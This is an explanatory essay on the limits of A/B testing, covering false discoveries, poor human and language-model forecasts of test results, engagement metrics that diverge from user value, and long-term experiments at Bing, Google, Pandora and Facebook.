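A company with a 10% success rate and badly underpowered tests would be wrong about more than half of its wins. The test that GuessTheTest reported as a 337% gain had about 3% power. Even at Microsoft's success rate, 63% of significant gains from tests like it would be false.

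The table applies the conventional threshold to every company, but some use a stricter one. In a comment on the paper, Kohavi explains that Airbnb's search team required a p-value below 0.01 and repeated any test that fell between 0.01 and 0.10. Among 230 useless ideas, the conventional threshold would let through about six false wins, and Airbnb's would let through about one. However, a test under Airbnb's rule needs about 50% more users to keep the same power.

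The arithmetic also assumes that every idea either works or does nothing. Many ideas do harm, and a harmful idea is less likely than a useless one to look like a win, so the true risk may be somewhat lower. But *False Discovery in A/B Testing* found a similar risk in data from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. About 70% of the effects were truly zero, and 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false.

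A false win has little effect on sales, since the change does nothing. The greater harm is that the team learns something untrue about its users. It may, for example, spend the next six months building on the false belief that people love rounded buttons.

### Asking people to predict results

Kohavi and colleagues wrote a quiz that asked people to guess the results of eight real A/B tests. For each test, people had to say whether A won, B won or there was no significant difference. Anyone who got six right would win a polo shirt. More than 200 people answered, and nobody won. The average score was 2.3, compared with 2.7 expected from random guessing. Only six people got five right. If 200 people had guessed at random, about 14 would have got five right and about four would have won shirts.

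At a conference in 2008, Kohavi asked an audience to predict the results of three more tests. About 150 people took part, and only one got the first two right, compared with about 17 expected from random guessing.

Ignorance can't explain scores below chance, since people who knew nothing would score at chance on average. The scores suggest that people shared intuitions that were wrong. However, Kohavi was using these quizzes to persuade people that they couldn't predict experiments, so he had a reason to choose tests with surprising results. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well people predict ordinary tests.

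Practitioners did better at predicting the result of the button experiment. Before any results were in, Kohavi and colleagues asked practitioners on LinkedIn how much rounded corners would change clicks. Among the 87 who had worked on more than ten A/B tests, the median forecast was 0.1%, and about half expected an effect between −0.5% and 0.5%. The eventual estimate was 0.21%. The respondents had volunteered, and the researchers used the poll only to judge what size of effect was plausible. Still, the respondents were far closer than the journal article because they expected almost no effect. People seem to learn from experience that most changes barely matter, which is useful but doesn't tell a company with 100 proposals which ten are the exceptions.

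Academics have studied forecasting more carefully, though not on web pages. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid online workers to alternate between pressing two keys for ten minutes, and varied the incentives, such as piece rates and donations to charity. They asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard people would work under 15 of these schemes. The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Senior and highly cited academics did no better than others. Experts also did no better than non-experts at ranking the schemes, which is the task most like choosing between designs.

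The megastudies led by Katherine Milkman, which test many interventions at once on the same population, were harder to forecast. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) reports on 54 programmes to encourage exercise, designed by 30 scientists and tested on 61,293 members of a gym chain. 45% of the programmes significantly increased gym visits during the four weeks they ran. That success rate is much higher than Bing's, perhaps because nobody had spent years optimising the gym's reminders. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

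The two studies' results probably differ because of the size of the effects. Most people can predict that workers will press keys faster if they are paid to. The gym programmes were all sensible attempts at the same goal, like the variants in an A/B test, and the differences between them were small.

Averaging the opinions of a whole design team, as DellaVigna and Pope's result might suggest, works only if people make different mistakes. Dooskin asked 15 experts to pick the winners of real web page tests. They agreed with one another fairly often, but their picks were no more accurate than chance. Dooskin estimated that their 15 opinions were equivalent to about two independent ones. When everyone in a meeting prefers the same design, they may agree because they have read the same books, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

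### Asking language models

Several companies now sell forecasts made by language models. A customer uploads two versions of a page, and the model picks the likely winner. Dooskin works for one of these companies, Squoosh, and tried the approach on 330 tests from the agency's library, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

The share of correct picks is almost useless as a measure here because the new version had won 76% of the tests, so a program that always picked it would be right 76% of the time without looking at either page. Dooskin therefore used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The model scored 0.14, slightly but detectably better than chance. On the 150 tests whose winners were statistically significant, it scored 0.11, which could easily have been luck.

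The model's predictions matched the doubtful winners more often than the solid ones. If it were predicting users' behaviour, they should have matched the solid winners more often. Dooskin's explanation is that the agency sometimes named a winner based on conventional wisdom about good design, and that the model had learned the same conventional wisdom from its training data.

Dooskin also asked the model to vote 16 to 20 times on each test and counted only the tests where the votes were lopsided. This looked promising at first. About half of the tests qualified, and on those with significant winners the model's kappa rose to 0.31. But in a fresh set of 109 tests, the model was unanimous on 33 and did worse than chance on those. It was right 76% of the time, while always choosing the new version would have been right 94% of the time. When another run covered 31 of the same tests, the model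 gave the same answer as before on every one. Thirty-three tests are too few to be conclusive, and the company has planned a larger trial.

These results are more credible because a vendor has little reason to publish findings so unfavourable to its product. They may not hold for newer models, but the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than Flash on the 159 tests used to evaluate both, so greater general ability may not help. Two screenshots may not contain enough information about who will visit the page and why.

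Researchers outside the industry have trouble checking such claims because companies rarely publish their tests. Liu, Cardoso and colleagues (2021), in *Datasets for Online Controlled Experiments*, found 13 public datasets. Most held a single experiment, but the Upworthy Research Archive holds 32,487, run from January 2013 to April 2015. Upworthy, a media site known for headlines that tease the reader, tested 2 to 14 versions of a story's headline or image on its visitors and counted the clicks. The archive includes thousands of tests that nobody would have written up, so it doesn't have the selection bias of the famous cases.

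Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), who work at Spotify, used the archive in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* to test whether a language model could stand in for the readers. In a simulated A/B test, the model plays a user who sees one of the versions, and the experimenter records its response. Without adjustment, the model's responses recovered only 39% of the effect on human readers, so a headline that raised clicks by 1 percentage point would have appeared to raise them by about 0.4.

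The researchers could close this gap by using past human tests to learn how the model's responses relate to people's, and then correcting for it. This correction assumes that the model's response captures everything about the change that affects people, and that the relation between the model's responses and people's is the same in the new test as in the old ones. Both assumptions are reasonable for one more headline on a site that has already tested thousands. They are much less reasonable for a feature that no user has seen, which is where a company would most like to skip the human test. Persson and colleagues conclude that a simulated test is correct "only by assumption", whereas a test on people is correct by design.

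Work on other kinds of experiment suggests the same. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an automated system for forecasting the conclusions of published field experiments. For 18% of the conclusions, its forecasts were almost always wrong. It seems safer to combine a model's predictions with data from a real A/B test, as *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) does. The predictions make the estimate more precise if they correlate with what users do, and the real data keeps the test valid even if they don't.

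### Whether testing pays

A company that can't predict which of its ideas will work can still benefit from testing them, even if the ideas get no better. Kohavi and colleagues imagine a team with ten ideas, of which a third are good, a third do nothing and a third do harm. If the team launches them all, the gains and losses roughly cancel, but if it tests them and keeps only the three or four good ones, it gets the gains without the losses.

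Rembrand Koning, Sharique Hasan and Aaron Chatterji looked for this benefit in *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (2022). They followed about 35,000 technology startups and used records of the software on each company's website to see which ones adopted an A/B testing tool and when. The few that did performed 30% to 100% better after a year of use. They also introduced more products and appeared to give up sooner on ideas that weren't working.

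The startups chose whether to test, so the study is observational. A startup might buy a testing tool because it has just raised money or hired a good product manager, and either could make it grow. The researchers compared each company with itself over time, which accounts for lasting differences between companies but not for changes that happened around the time it adopted the tool. The size of the effect is also a reason for some doubt, since 20 successes at Airbnb added up to 6%, although young companies have more room to improve. Testing probably helped, but it is much less certain that it helped this much.

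The main measure of performance was traffic to the company's website, so even the best evidence that A/B testing works shows only that companies that measure a behaviour get more of it.

Teams put forward ideas they believe in, and between two thirds and nine tenths of those ideas fail to move the chosen metric. A designer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how users will respond, and so is agreement among colleagues. But a success rate only measures whether ideas moved the metric, which may not capture what users value. If a designer makes a page calmer and easier to read, and people like it but buy the same amount, the company records a failure, while an idea that tricks people into buying more counts as a success. A 10% success rate could mean that designers misjudged their users or that the metric missed what users valued, and running more tests with the same metric can't show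 which.

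## Why more use need not mean more value

When a change makes people use a product more, the company usually concludes that they like it better. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which this conclusion can be badly wrong. The company in the model wants only to make its users happy, but it works out what they want from what they do. The error can therefore arise even without advertising, which critics of social media often blame because it rewards companies for holding people's attention.

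The paper compares this company to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, and the host refills it. The guest may be delighted, or he may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away. The host can't tell which from how much the guest ate. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely have assumed that the guest wanted more.

### The model

Imagine somebody who opens a video app and watches one item after another. Her considered self thinks ahead and weighs the app against other uses of her time. Her impulses respond only to the item in front of her. Kleinberg and colleagues call these "system 2" and "system 1", and describe a visit with four numbers:

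- v is the average value of an item to her considered self, for as long as she still wants to watch.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time that one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that her considered self still wants more.
- p is the chance, after each item, that impulse carries her on to the next one regardless. The paper calls this "moreishness".

A user's visit has two phases. In the first, her considered self wants to be there. She watches one item, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, for an average of 1/(1−q) items. Each item gives her v in value but makes her give up W, so she gains v − W per item.

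In the second phase she has had enough, but she can't leave until impulse lets her. She watches one unwanted item with probability p, another with probability p², and so on, for an average of p/(1−p). These items give her considered self nothing and still cost W each. Adding the two phases gives:

Expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Expected net value = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

Her considered self also decides whether to open the app. It foresees both phases, and if it expects their net value to be negative, she stays away and the session length is zero.

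### Two changes that look the same

Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, and impulse plays no part. The company tests two changes. One finds more videos that she wants to see, which raises q to 5/6. The other starts the next video automatically, which raises p to 0.5.

| Version | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| More that she wants (q = 5/6, p = 0) | 6 | 3 |
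| Harder to stop (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 6 | 1.5 |

An A/B test would show that both changes increase session length by 20%, although one raises the value of a visit by 20% and the other cuts it by 40%. Testing on more users would only measure the increase in session length more precisely.

If the company keeps launching whatever lengthens sessions, it may keep raising p. The value of a visit reaches zero when the unwanted items cancel out the 2.5 she gains in the first phase. This happens when p/(1−p) = 2.5, or p is about 0.71, at which point she watches 7.5 items per visit. If p rises any further, she quits, and the company's metric, which had risen with every launch, falls to zero.

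Sessions are longest exactly when they are worthless to the user, because the company can keep raising p, which lengthens her sessions, until a visit is worth nothing to her. If it raised p any further, it would lose her.

Raising p isn't always harmful, because the videos that are hardest to stop watching may also be the most enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + p. The value of a visit then climbs to about 4.0, at a p of 0.55 and a session length of 6.2 items. Up to that point, a company that pursued longer sessions would also benefit its users. Past it, value falls as sessions lengthen, reaching zero again at 11.9 items. The company couldn't detect the turning point from session length alone, because session length increases both before and after it.

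Longer sessions can also be worse for a user who isn't acting on impulse. A person who wants to fix a tap might watch one short video or a long series that gets to the point slowly. In the model, the series has a lower v, and it has a higher q because she still needs more after each part. With p = 0, v = 1.2 and q = 0.875, she watches eight items instead of five and gains 1.6 instead of 2.5, even though she decides sensibly at every step. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most-used version isn't the most valuable, the most-used version is either more moreish or, as here, longer and less valuable per item.

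They apply similar reasoning to the number of suggested videos a site should show. More suggestions give people a better choice, but also make it more likely that one of them will keep someone watching who meant to leave. A company that picks the number by testing session length will therefore tend to show too many, though they also construct a case where the test leads it to show too few.

In the model, maximising use is a good policy when nothing on the site is very moreish and every item is worth about the same. The version with the longest sessions will then give users nearly as much value as any other. A library of recorded lectures might come close to meeting these conditions, though a feed that also includes celebrity gossip probably wouldn't.

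### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply, as the claim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

The video app shows one way this happens. Session length may be a good guide to value before anyone tries to increase it, because people spend longer on things they like. But a company that selects changes for their effect on session length will accept any change that increases it, including those that work only because people act on impulse. Such changes may become more tempting as a product matures and real improvements get harder to find.

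*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that the signals companies collect in the largest volumes disproportionately reflect quick emotional reactions. An algorithm trained on clicks will therefore learn more about what people react to than about what they value.

Goodhart's law is a useful warning, but it doesn't specify when a measure will fail or how badly. The model is more precise about session length, which fails exactly when a company can raise it through p or by trading v for q. For an AI assistant trained on live user signals, such as the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, the same question is how easily training can raise the signal without making the answers better.

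### Data that could separate the two cases

A company could ask people how long they had wanted to spend and compare this with how long they stayed. With the harder-to-stop version, the user watched six items but wanted only five, while with the better version she wanted all six. The number of unwanted items equals p/(1−p), so p must be 0.5 in the harder-to-stop version. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making unwanted time a new target, because people who never visit have no unwanted time. In the example where enjoyment rises with p, the best version for the user still includes about 1.2 unwanted items per visit.

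Satisfaction surveys can help too, but the company has to compare the answers between variants. Within the harder-to-stop version, the model gives an average net value of about 0.8 for visits of five items and 2.6 for visits of ten, because a very long visit usually means the user found a lot she wanted. A company that checked only whether people were happier after long visits would find that they were, but miss that the change had made the average visit worse.

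Surveys produce far less data than behaviour does, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them mainly to learn where behaviour is a reliable guide to what users want. Where the two agree, a company can rely on its behavioural data.

An experiment can also count the people who stop visiting. Suppose W, the value of what else users could do with their time, is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. Everyone uses the original version and the better one. With the harder-to-stop version, a visit has negative value for anyone whose W is above 1.25, so a quarter of users stop coming. Those who remain still watch six items per visit, so the two changes look identical if analysts average over visits. If they count absent users as zero, the average for the harder-to-stop version falls to 4.5 items per user, below the original's five.

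Design changes can also help show which content is moreish. A reminder to take a break gives people a chance to act on their considered preferences. Those who still want to watch will mostly carry on, while those who were watching on impulse will leave. If many people leave straight after a reminder, the content is probably moreish. Similarly, if autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. But these inferences depend on the designer's assumptions about how a break or autoplay affects people, which behavioural data alone can't confirm. According to a Cornell press release on Newswise, the researchers were working with platform designers to find out which interventions make users happier.

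*Compass* (2026) describes a video feed that collects some of this information directly. The feed prompts people to record their reflective preferences as they scroll, and lets them choose how often it interrupts. It also repeatedly readjusts its recommendations to match those preferences, because people's viewing behaviour can gradually shift the feed away from them.

Without such tools, users have to teach the algorithm through their behaviour. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, modelled users who do this on purpose. A man who wants calm music while he works might skip a favourite singer, because he knows that once he starts listening he will go on for a long time and the algorithm will play more of her. He gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. In the model this works only for users who look far enough ahead, and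 everyone else ends up with what serves the algorithm's objective. Adding a button that takes a moment's effort and brings no immediate reward greatly reduces the foresight users need, because they can then signal that they don't want something without having to leave.

Shirali applies the model to chatbots too. An engineer who wants a quick answer is better off with a short conversation, even if the company charges per request. A therapy chatbot might keep people talking by validating their feelings while delaying real progress.

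### Return visits and ratings

A video that somebody can't stop watching tonight may give her no reason to come back next week. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use this idea to infer value from return visits. The researchers, who work at Meta, think Kleinberg and colleagues' user is too binary, because she either visits or quits. In their own model, every past visit raises the rate at which a user returns, and the effect fades with time:

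Rate of visits = base rate + the sum, over past visits, of a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

Here s is the time since the past visit, a₁ depends on how moreish its content was, and a₂ depends on how valuable it was. The key assumption is that β₁ is larger than β₂, so the effect of impulse fades faster. In the paper's simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time the effect of impulse has dropped to about 2% of its initial strength and the effect of value to 37%. Because the two effects fade at different rates, a long enough record of visits lets the company estimate a₁ and a₂ separately and recommend content for its value alone.

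Agarwal and colleagues prove that this works under certain conditions. One is that the content of a visit doesn't depend on when the user visited before, which would rule out a feed that updates itself after every visit. They tested the method only on data simulated from their own model, which shows that it can recover the right answer when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real people.

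*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) also links return visits to value. In its model, people come back more often if past sessions were good enough, but their interest declines when they consume too much. Even a company that cares only about long-term use therefore has a reason to suggest breaks.

Return visits can fail as a measure of value for the same reason as session length, because impulse brings people back as well as keeping them there. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a company could raise its number of daily users by making each session so moreish that its short-lived effect keeps bringing people back. They also leave out long-term addiction, in which people return whatever their last visit was like. By this measure, someone who checks an app forty times a day out of habit would look like one of its most satisfied users.

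People may also return because they have no better alternative. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a return visit shows only that the user expects a net value above zero. The user in the example comes back just as reliably when a visit is worth 1.5 as when it is worth 3. With some products, use falls because the product has worked. A person who finds a flat stops visiting the property site, and a student whose assistant explains fractions well may not need to ask again.

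*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) uses ratings instead. It assumes that people choose what to watch based on both its lasting value and its immediate appeal, and that they give lasting value more weight when rating, because rating takes more thought than choosing. The difference between people's choices and their ratings then helps to separate lasting value from immediate appeal. The result depends on the assumption about ratings, which is plausible for films, but a thumbs-up given in the middle of a conversation may take no more thought than a click.

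They also explain why a company can't simply recommend whatever is most worthwhile. One of them once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. A recommendation helps only if the person takes it up, so it must also be tempting enough to compete with the alternatives. If a student is avoiding exam revision, it may be best to recommend nothing.

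### Whose wants count

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the considered self's preferences as the person's actual ones, so their formula for net value gives no weight to impulsive pleasure. The unwanted sixth video counts as a loss of 1 even if the user enjoys it. If her enjoyment were worth 1.2, the harder-to-stop version would be slightly better for her than the original, so the claim that it harms her depends on leaving that enjoyment out.

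*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises economists for assuming that each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. It describes a man called Joe who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, Joe might find no decisive reason to rank one above the other, since cake is more enjoyable and fruit is healthier. He could then take whichever was at the front without making any mistake. If so, economists could not learn what he really wants by imagining him without his psychological flaws, because he would have no hidden preference to discover.

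This objection is strong when a woman watches six videos and says afterwards that five would have been enough, because her later judgement isn't obviously the true one. It is much weaker when someone keeps deleting an app and reinstalling it. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that a model with two selves may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit, but they are more sceptical about applying it to everyday inconsistencies.

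*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the idea of considered preferences by basing them on structural rationality, or whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of on how she reasons, so the idea doesn't require an inner agent. This defense may rescue the concept, but a company would still have to find out what a user's considered preferences are, and sometimes she may not have any.

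Defenders of revealed preference can add that people usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, traces this argument to John Stuart Mill, who thought that ordinary people know far more about their own lives than anyone else can, while society has only general presumptions that may not fit the case. An engineer who classes celebrity gossip as junk food may not know that a nurse reads it to unwind after a night shift. Defenders can also appeal to dignity. Even if the engineer is right about what would make the nurse happier, it is her life, and she may reasonably resent his managing it.

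Sunstein proposes respecting people's choices about their own lives when those choices are well informed and reasonably free of bias, unless there is strong evidence of harm. He also distinguishes paternalism about means, such as a satnav correcting a driver's route, from paternalism about ends, which would be like choosing her destination for her. By this standard, a break reminder that a user switches on herself and a feed that follows her written preferences are both easy to defend. Demoting gossip because the company thinks science is better for people is much harder to defend.

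Leaving people to their own choices isn't a neutral alternative, however, because something has to go at the front of the cafeteria counter and at the top of a feed. If the order changes what people choose, there may be no fact about what they would have chosen without the company's influence. People also reveal preferences when they delete an app, set a time limit or pay for software that blocks a site, and a company that counts only clicks and minutes ignores these.

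### What the model leaves open

The paper contains no data from real users, and the numbers in the video example are invented, so the model shows that longer sessions can go with lower value, but not how often they do. Experiments that measure regret and overuse provide some evidence on this for particular products. Companies also rarely judge a product by session length alone, and a guardrail on the number of active users would detect some of the changes that drive people away.

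The model may also be too optimistic about users. It assumes that they correctly predict, on average, what a visit will be worth, though they don't need to know p or q. This is why the worst outcome in the model is a value of zero, after which people leave. Suppose the company raises p to 0.8, but a user still believes it is 0.5. She expects to gain 1.5 from each visit but loses 1.5, while her sessions grow to nine items. She keeps coming back, and the company has no reason to stop at 0.71. If she learns from experience, she will eventually quit, but that could take months, and a two-week test would record only the longer sessions.

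## Long-running experiments in which the first result misled

A bug in one of Bing's experiments gave people very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues reported in 2012 that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, more than twice the revenue gain from the longer ad headlines, Bing's most profitable idea. People searched more because their first queries had failed, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked useful next to the ordinary results.

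Bing's executives measured progress by the company's share of all searches and by its revenue, so the bug counted as a success by their goals. Nobody wanted to keep it, but the experimenters needed a criterion that would have rejected it.

### Why Bing counts visits

They found one by splitting the number of queries into two parts:

Queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose the average person has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 increases the total to 22, a gain of 10%. If disappointed users later cut back to 8 sessions a month, the total falls to 17.6, below the original 20. A two-week test would show the extra queries but miss most of the lost sessions.

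Queries per session is hard to interpret by itself. It can rise because people are struggling, and it can fall because they found the answer sooner or gave up. Sessions per user is clearer, because people who are happy with a search engine should use it for more of their questions. Bing made this metric a key part of its overall evaluation criterion, and Kohavi and colleagues advise raising revenue only in ways that don't reduce sessions per user.

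The choice assumes that poor results eventually drive people away, and Bing later tested this by making its results worse on purpose. People put more effort into rewording their queries and gradually came back less often, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Kohavi and colleagues followed people after a bug gave them a really bad experience, and found that their behaviour still hadn't fully returned to normal three months after the experiment.

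### How Google measured what users had learned

Such after-effects are a nuisance if the same people are needed for another test, but they also let researchers measure what users have learned. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google did this. The researchers wanted to know whether the ads people see today change how willing they are to click on ads in future. They call a decline in willingness "ads blindness" and an increase "ads sightedness".

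Suppose a results page has two ads, and people click on each in 1% of searches, for a total of 2 clicks per 100 searches. A test adds a third ad, and the total rises to 3. Over the next three months, people in the treatment group learn to skip the ads, and the rate for each falls to 0.6%. The three ads now get 1.8 clicks per 100 searches, fewer than the 2 clicks from the original page.

A three-month test can't by itself establish that people learned anything, because the gap between the groups also changes with the season and with every other update to the ads system. The learned effect is also usually much subtler than in this example. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to remove the effects of seasons and updates with a statistical model.

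The revised design shows both groups the same page for a while after the long exposure. In the example, two ads would then get 2 clicks per 100 searches from the control group and 1.2 from the treatment group. Because the pages are identical, the difference must come from what people saw before. A similar comparison before the test checks that the groups behaved alike to begin with.

This method gives an answer only at the end. To follow the learning as it happened, the researchers ran a second experiment alongside the first, showing the treatment page to a newly drawn group each day. Before then, these people had nearly always seen the normal page. Each day, the newcomers and the long-term treatment group saw the same page, so the difference in their behavior measured what the long-term group had learned so far.

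The researchers tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly this curve:

Learned effect after t days = L × (1 − e^(−λt))

Here L is the eventual effect and λ is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten changes. Seeing good ads made people more willing to click, and seeing bad ads made them less willing. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) defines an ad's quality by how relevant it is and how good the page it links to is.

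Google used these results to build a decision metric that predicts long-term effects from short-term measures of quality. In 2011 it also changed the auction that selects ads to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they clicked. On phones, where the learned effects were strong, it cut the number of ads by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

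One weakness is that Google recognised people by their cookies. Anyone who cleared them dropped out, and those who remained may have been unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply, fairly convincingly, that there is no reason for such a bias to vary with ad quality. A bigger limitation is the small number of studies. Each took about three months, so even Google had very few on which to base its predictions.

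People at Google still disagreed about ads after this research. The Star's *Google search upgrades make it harder for websites to win traffic* (2020) reports that in 2015 the company decided to test a fourth ad above the search results. Some employees warned that it could make the results worse, and a person familiar with the discussions said the company was under pressure to meet Wall Street's expectations. A fourth ad could have passed a long-term test if the ads were good enough, but the account suggests that revenue growth was a major factor in the decision.

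### Ads on Pandora and Facebook

Pandora, an internet radio service, tested how ads affect listening. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which included almost 35 million listeners and ran for 21 months from June 2014. Pandora interrupted the music three, four or six times an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads each time, and assigned 1% of its listeners to each of the nine combinations. Many ad slots went unfilled because no suitable ad was available, but the group assigned the most ads still heard more than twice as many as the group assigned the fewest.

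Pandora listeners who heard more ads listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and were less likely to still be using Pandora in the final month. The effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have shown. These listeners also bought more ad-free subscriptions, which is unusually good evidence that people wanted fewer ads, because they paid to avoid them.

Ads don't always put people off, though. Goli and colleagues cite an experiment in which a search engine's users searched more when its ads were more prominent, perhaps because the ads were informative. Facebook kept a random group of users free of ads in their feeds for years, as part of a holdout that Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, says it uses to measure the combined effect of many experiments. *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) reports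 that, among 53,083 users, those with and without ads did not differ significantly in how much they valued Facebook, which the researchers measured by offering people real incentives to deactivate their accounts. Ads may already have driven away some of the people who disliked them most, leaving them out of the comparison. Another possible reason is that it is easier to scroll past an ad than to sit through one between songs.

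### Fewer notifications and less clickbait

For more than a year, Facebook ran an experiment that filtered out notifications it judged irrelevant to the recipient. Sigerson and colleagues, citing a 2022 post by Meta's analytics team, report that people who got fewer notifications at first spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but were spending more after a year. The initial drop is unsurprising, because notifications bring people back to an app. Sigerson and colleagues don't give the size of either effect. A company that judged the change by time spent in the first few weeks would have rejected it.

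A likely explanation is that people who get many pointless notifications learn to ignore them or switch them off, much as Google's users learned to ignore bad ads. Twitter got a similar result by training a system to account for a notification's later effects when deciding whether to send it. In *Should I send this notification?* (2022), the best version sent fewer notifications, people opened a larger share of them, and the number of daily users rose. Fewer people seemed to become unreachable by notification, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

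The share of people who click on a notification is a poor guide to whether it was worth sending. Meta (2022) describes a model at Instagram that sent a daily digest to the people most likely to click. The click rate went up, but a large share of the digests went to people who already used Instagram a lot and would often have seen the same stories without one.

Low-quality content can also look good in a short test. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a random group of Facebook users whose feeds lacked some of the usual protections against low-quality posts. The protections that mattered most were against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show ads. After a month, these users were more active than everyone else by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were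 less active.

An early result also misled YouTube when it demoted videos that it classed as trashy or like tabloid journalism. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change. In both cases, people used the product more when it served them better content, but the increase took months to appear.

### How often the first result is wrong

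Like the stories about wrong designers, these cases are a biased sample. Most of the experts at the workshop thought it rare for a short-term gain to become a long-term loss or the other way round. Kohavi and colleagues couldn't find a single experiment at Microsoft in which a significant result had become a significant result in the opposite direction because users adjusted to the change. At Netflix, researchers compared the decisions that 200 tests would have led to after two weeks with those after two months, and 95% were the same.

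The Netflix figure is less reassuring than it looks, because if only 10% of changes are worth launching, a company that never launched anything would be right 90% of the time. Two months may also be too short a test, since Facebook's clickbait result was still positive after one month. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that little systematic public evidence exists about how effects change over time, partly because companies run long tests mainly on their most important changes.

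Even if reversals are rare overall, the workshop's experts expected them mostly in changes to the quality or relevance of content, in games that charge players aggressively, and in some pricing tests. Clickbait and aggressive charging both bring in more clicks or money in the short term by giving people something worse. Short tests are therefore least reliable when a company most needs to know whether it is serving its users or exploiting them.

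An effect can also change in size without changing direction. Pinterest tested badges, the small markers on an app's icon that signal something new, for more than a year. At first they raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the increase later shrank to 2.5%. This is a novelty effect, in which people respond to a change partly because it is new. Microsoft's test of opening Hotmail in a new tab also showed a novelty effect, probably because surprised users clicked the link again to see what would happen.

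Experimenters often see novelty effects where there are none. A test's first days include few users, so the estimate starts far from the truth, and its drift towards the truth looks like people changing their minds. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that when a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that would be normal after 21 days. In one test they graph, a loss seemed to be turning steadily into a gain over four days, although both groups had seen the same page. To check for a real novelty effect, a company can look only at new users, who have no old version to compare with, or leave out the first week.

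### Choosing a short-run proxy

Most tests last two weeks or less, but companies care about results over quarters and years, so they need something they can measure in two weeks that predicts those results. Sigerson and colleagues think chatbot developers may face a similar problem when they adjust a model or its instructions.

The simplest proxy is an early reading of the same metric, such as daily users in the first week as a guide to daily users after six months. The workshop's experts found this hard to improve on, but it doesn't work everywhere. Most people book holidays too rarely for a travel company to learn much from a week of bookings, so it has to look for earlier signs of intent.

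Checking which behaviours go with long-term use is an unreliable way to find such signs, because a behaviour can accompany long-term use without causing it. For example, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) finds that people typically return about 2.7 hours sooner after sessions longer than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. It describes this evidence as observational, but uses such patterns to choose rewards for a recommendation system. Somebody with a free weekend will have long sessions and return quickly. If the company lengthens her sessions by starting the next video automatically, she has no more free time than before, and she may not return any sooner.

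Goli and colleagues checked this kind of reasoning against Pandora's experiment. They analysed the same service with several standard methods for observational data, including ones that control for many differences between listeners. These methods implied that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but the experiment showed that more ads increased them.

Past experiments are a better source. A company can measure how much each past test changed the candidate proxy and the long-term outcome, then check whether the two effects are correlated. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) presents a method, developed at Google, for using past experiments to combine several metrics into one proxy.

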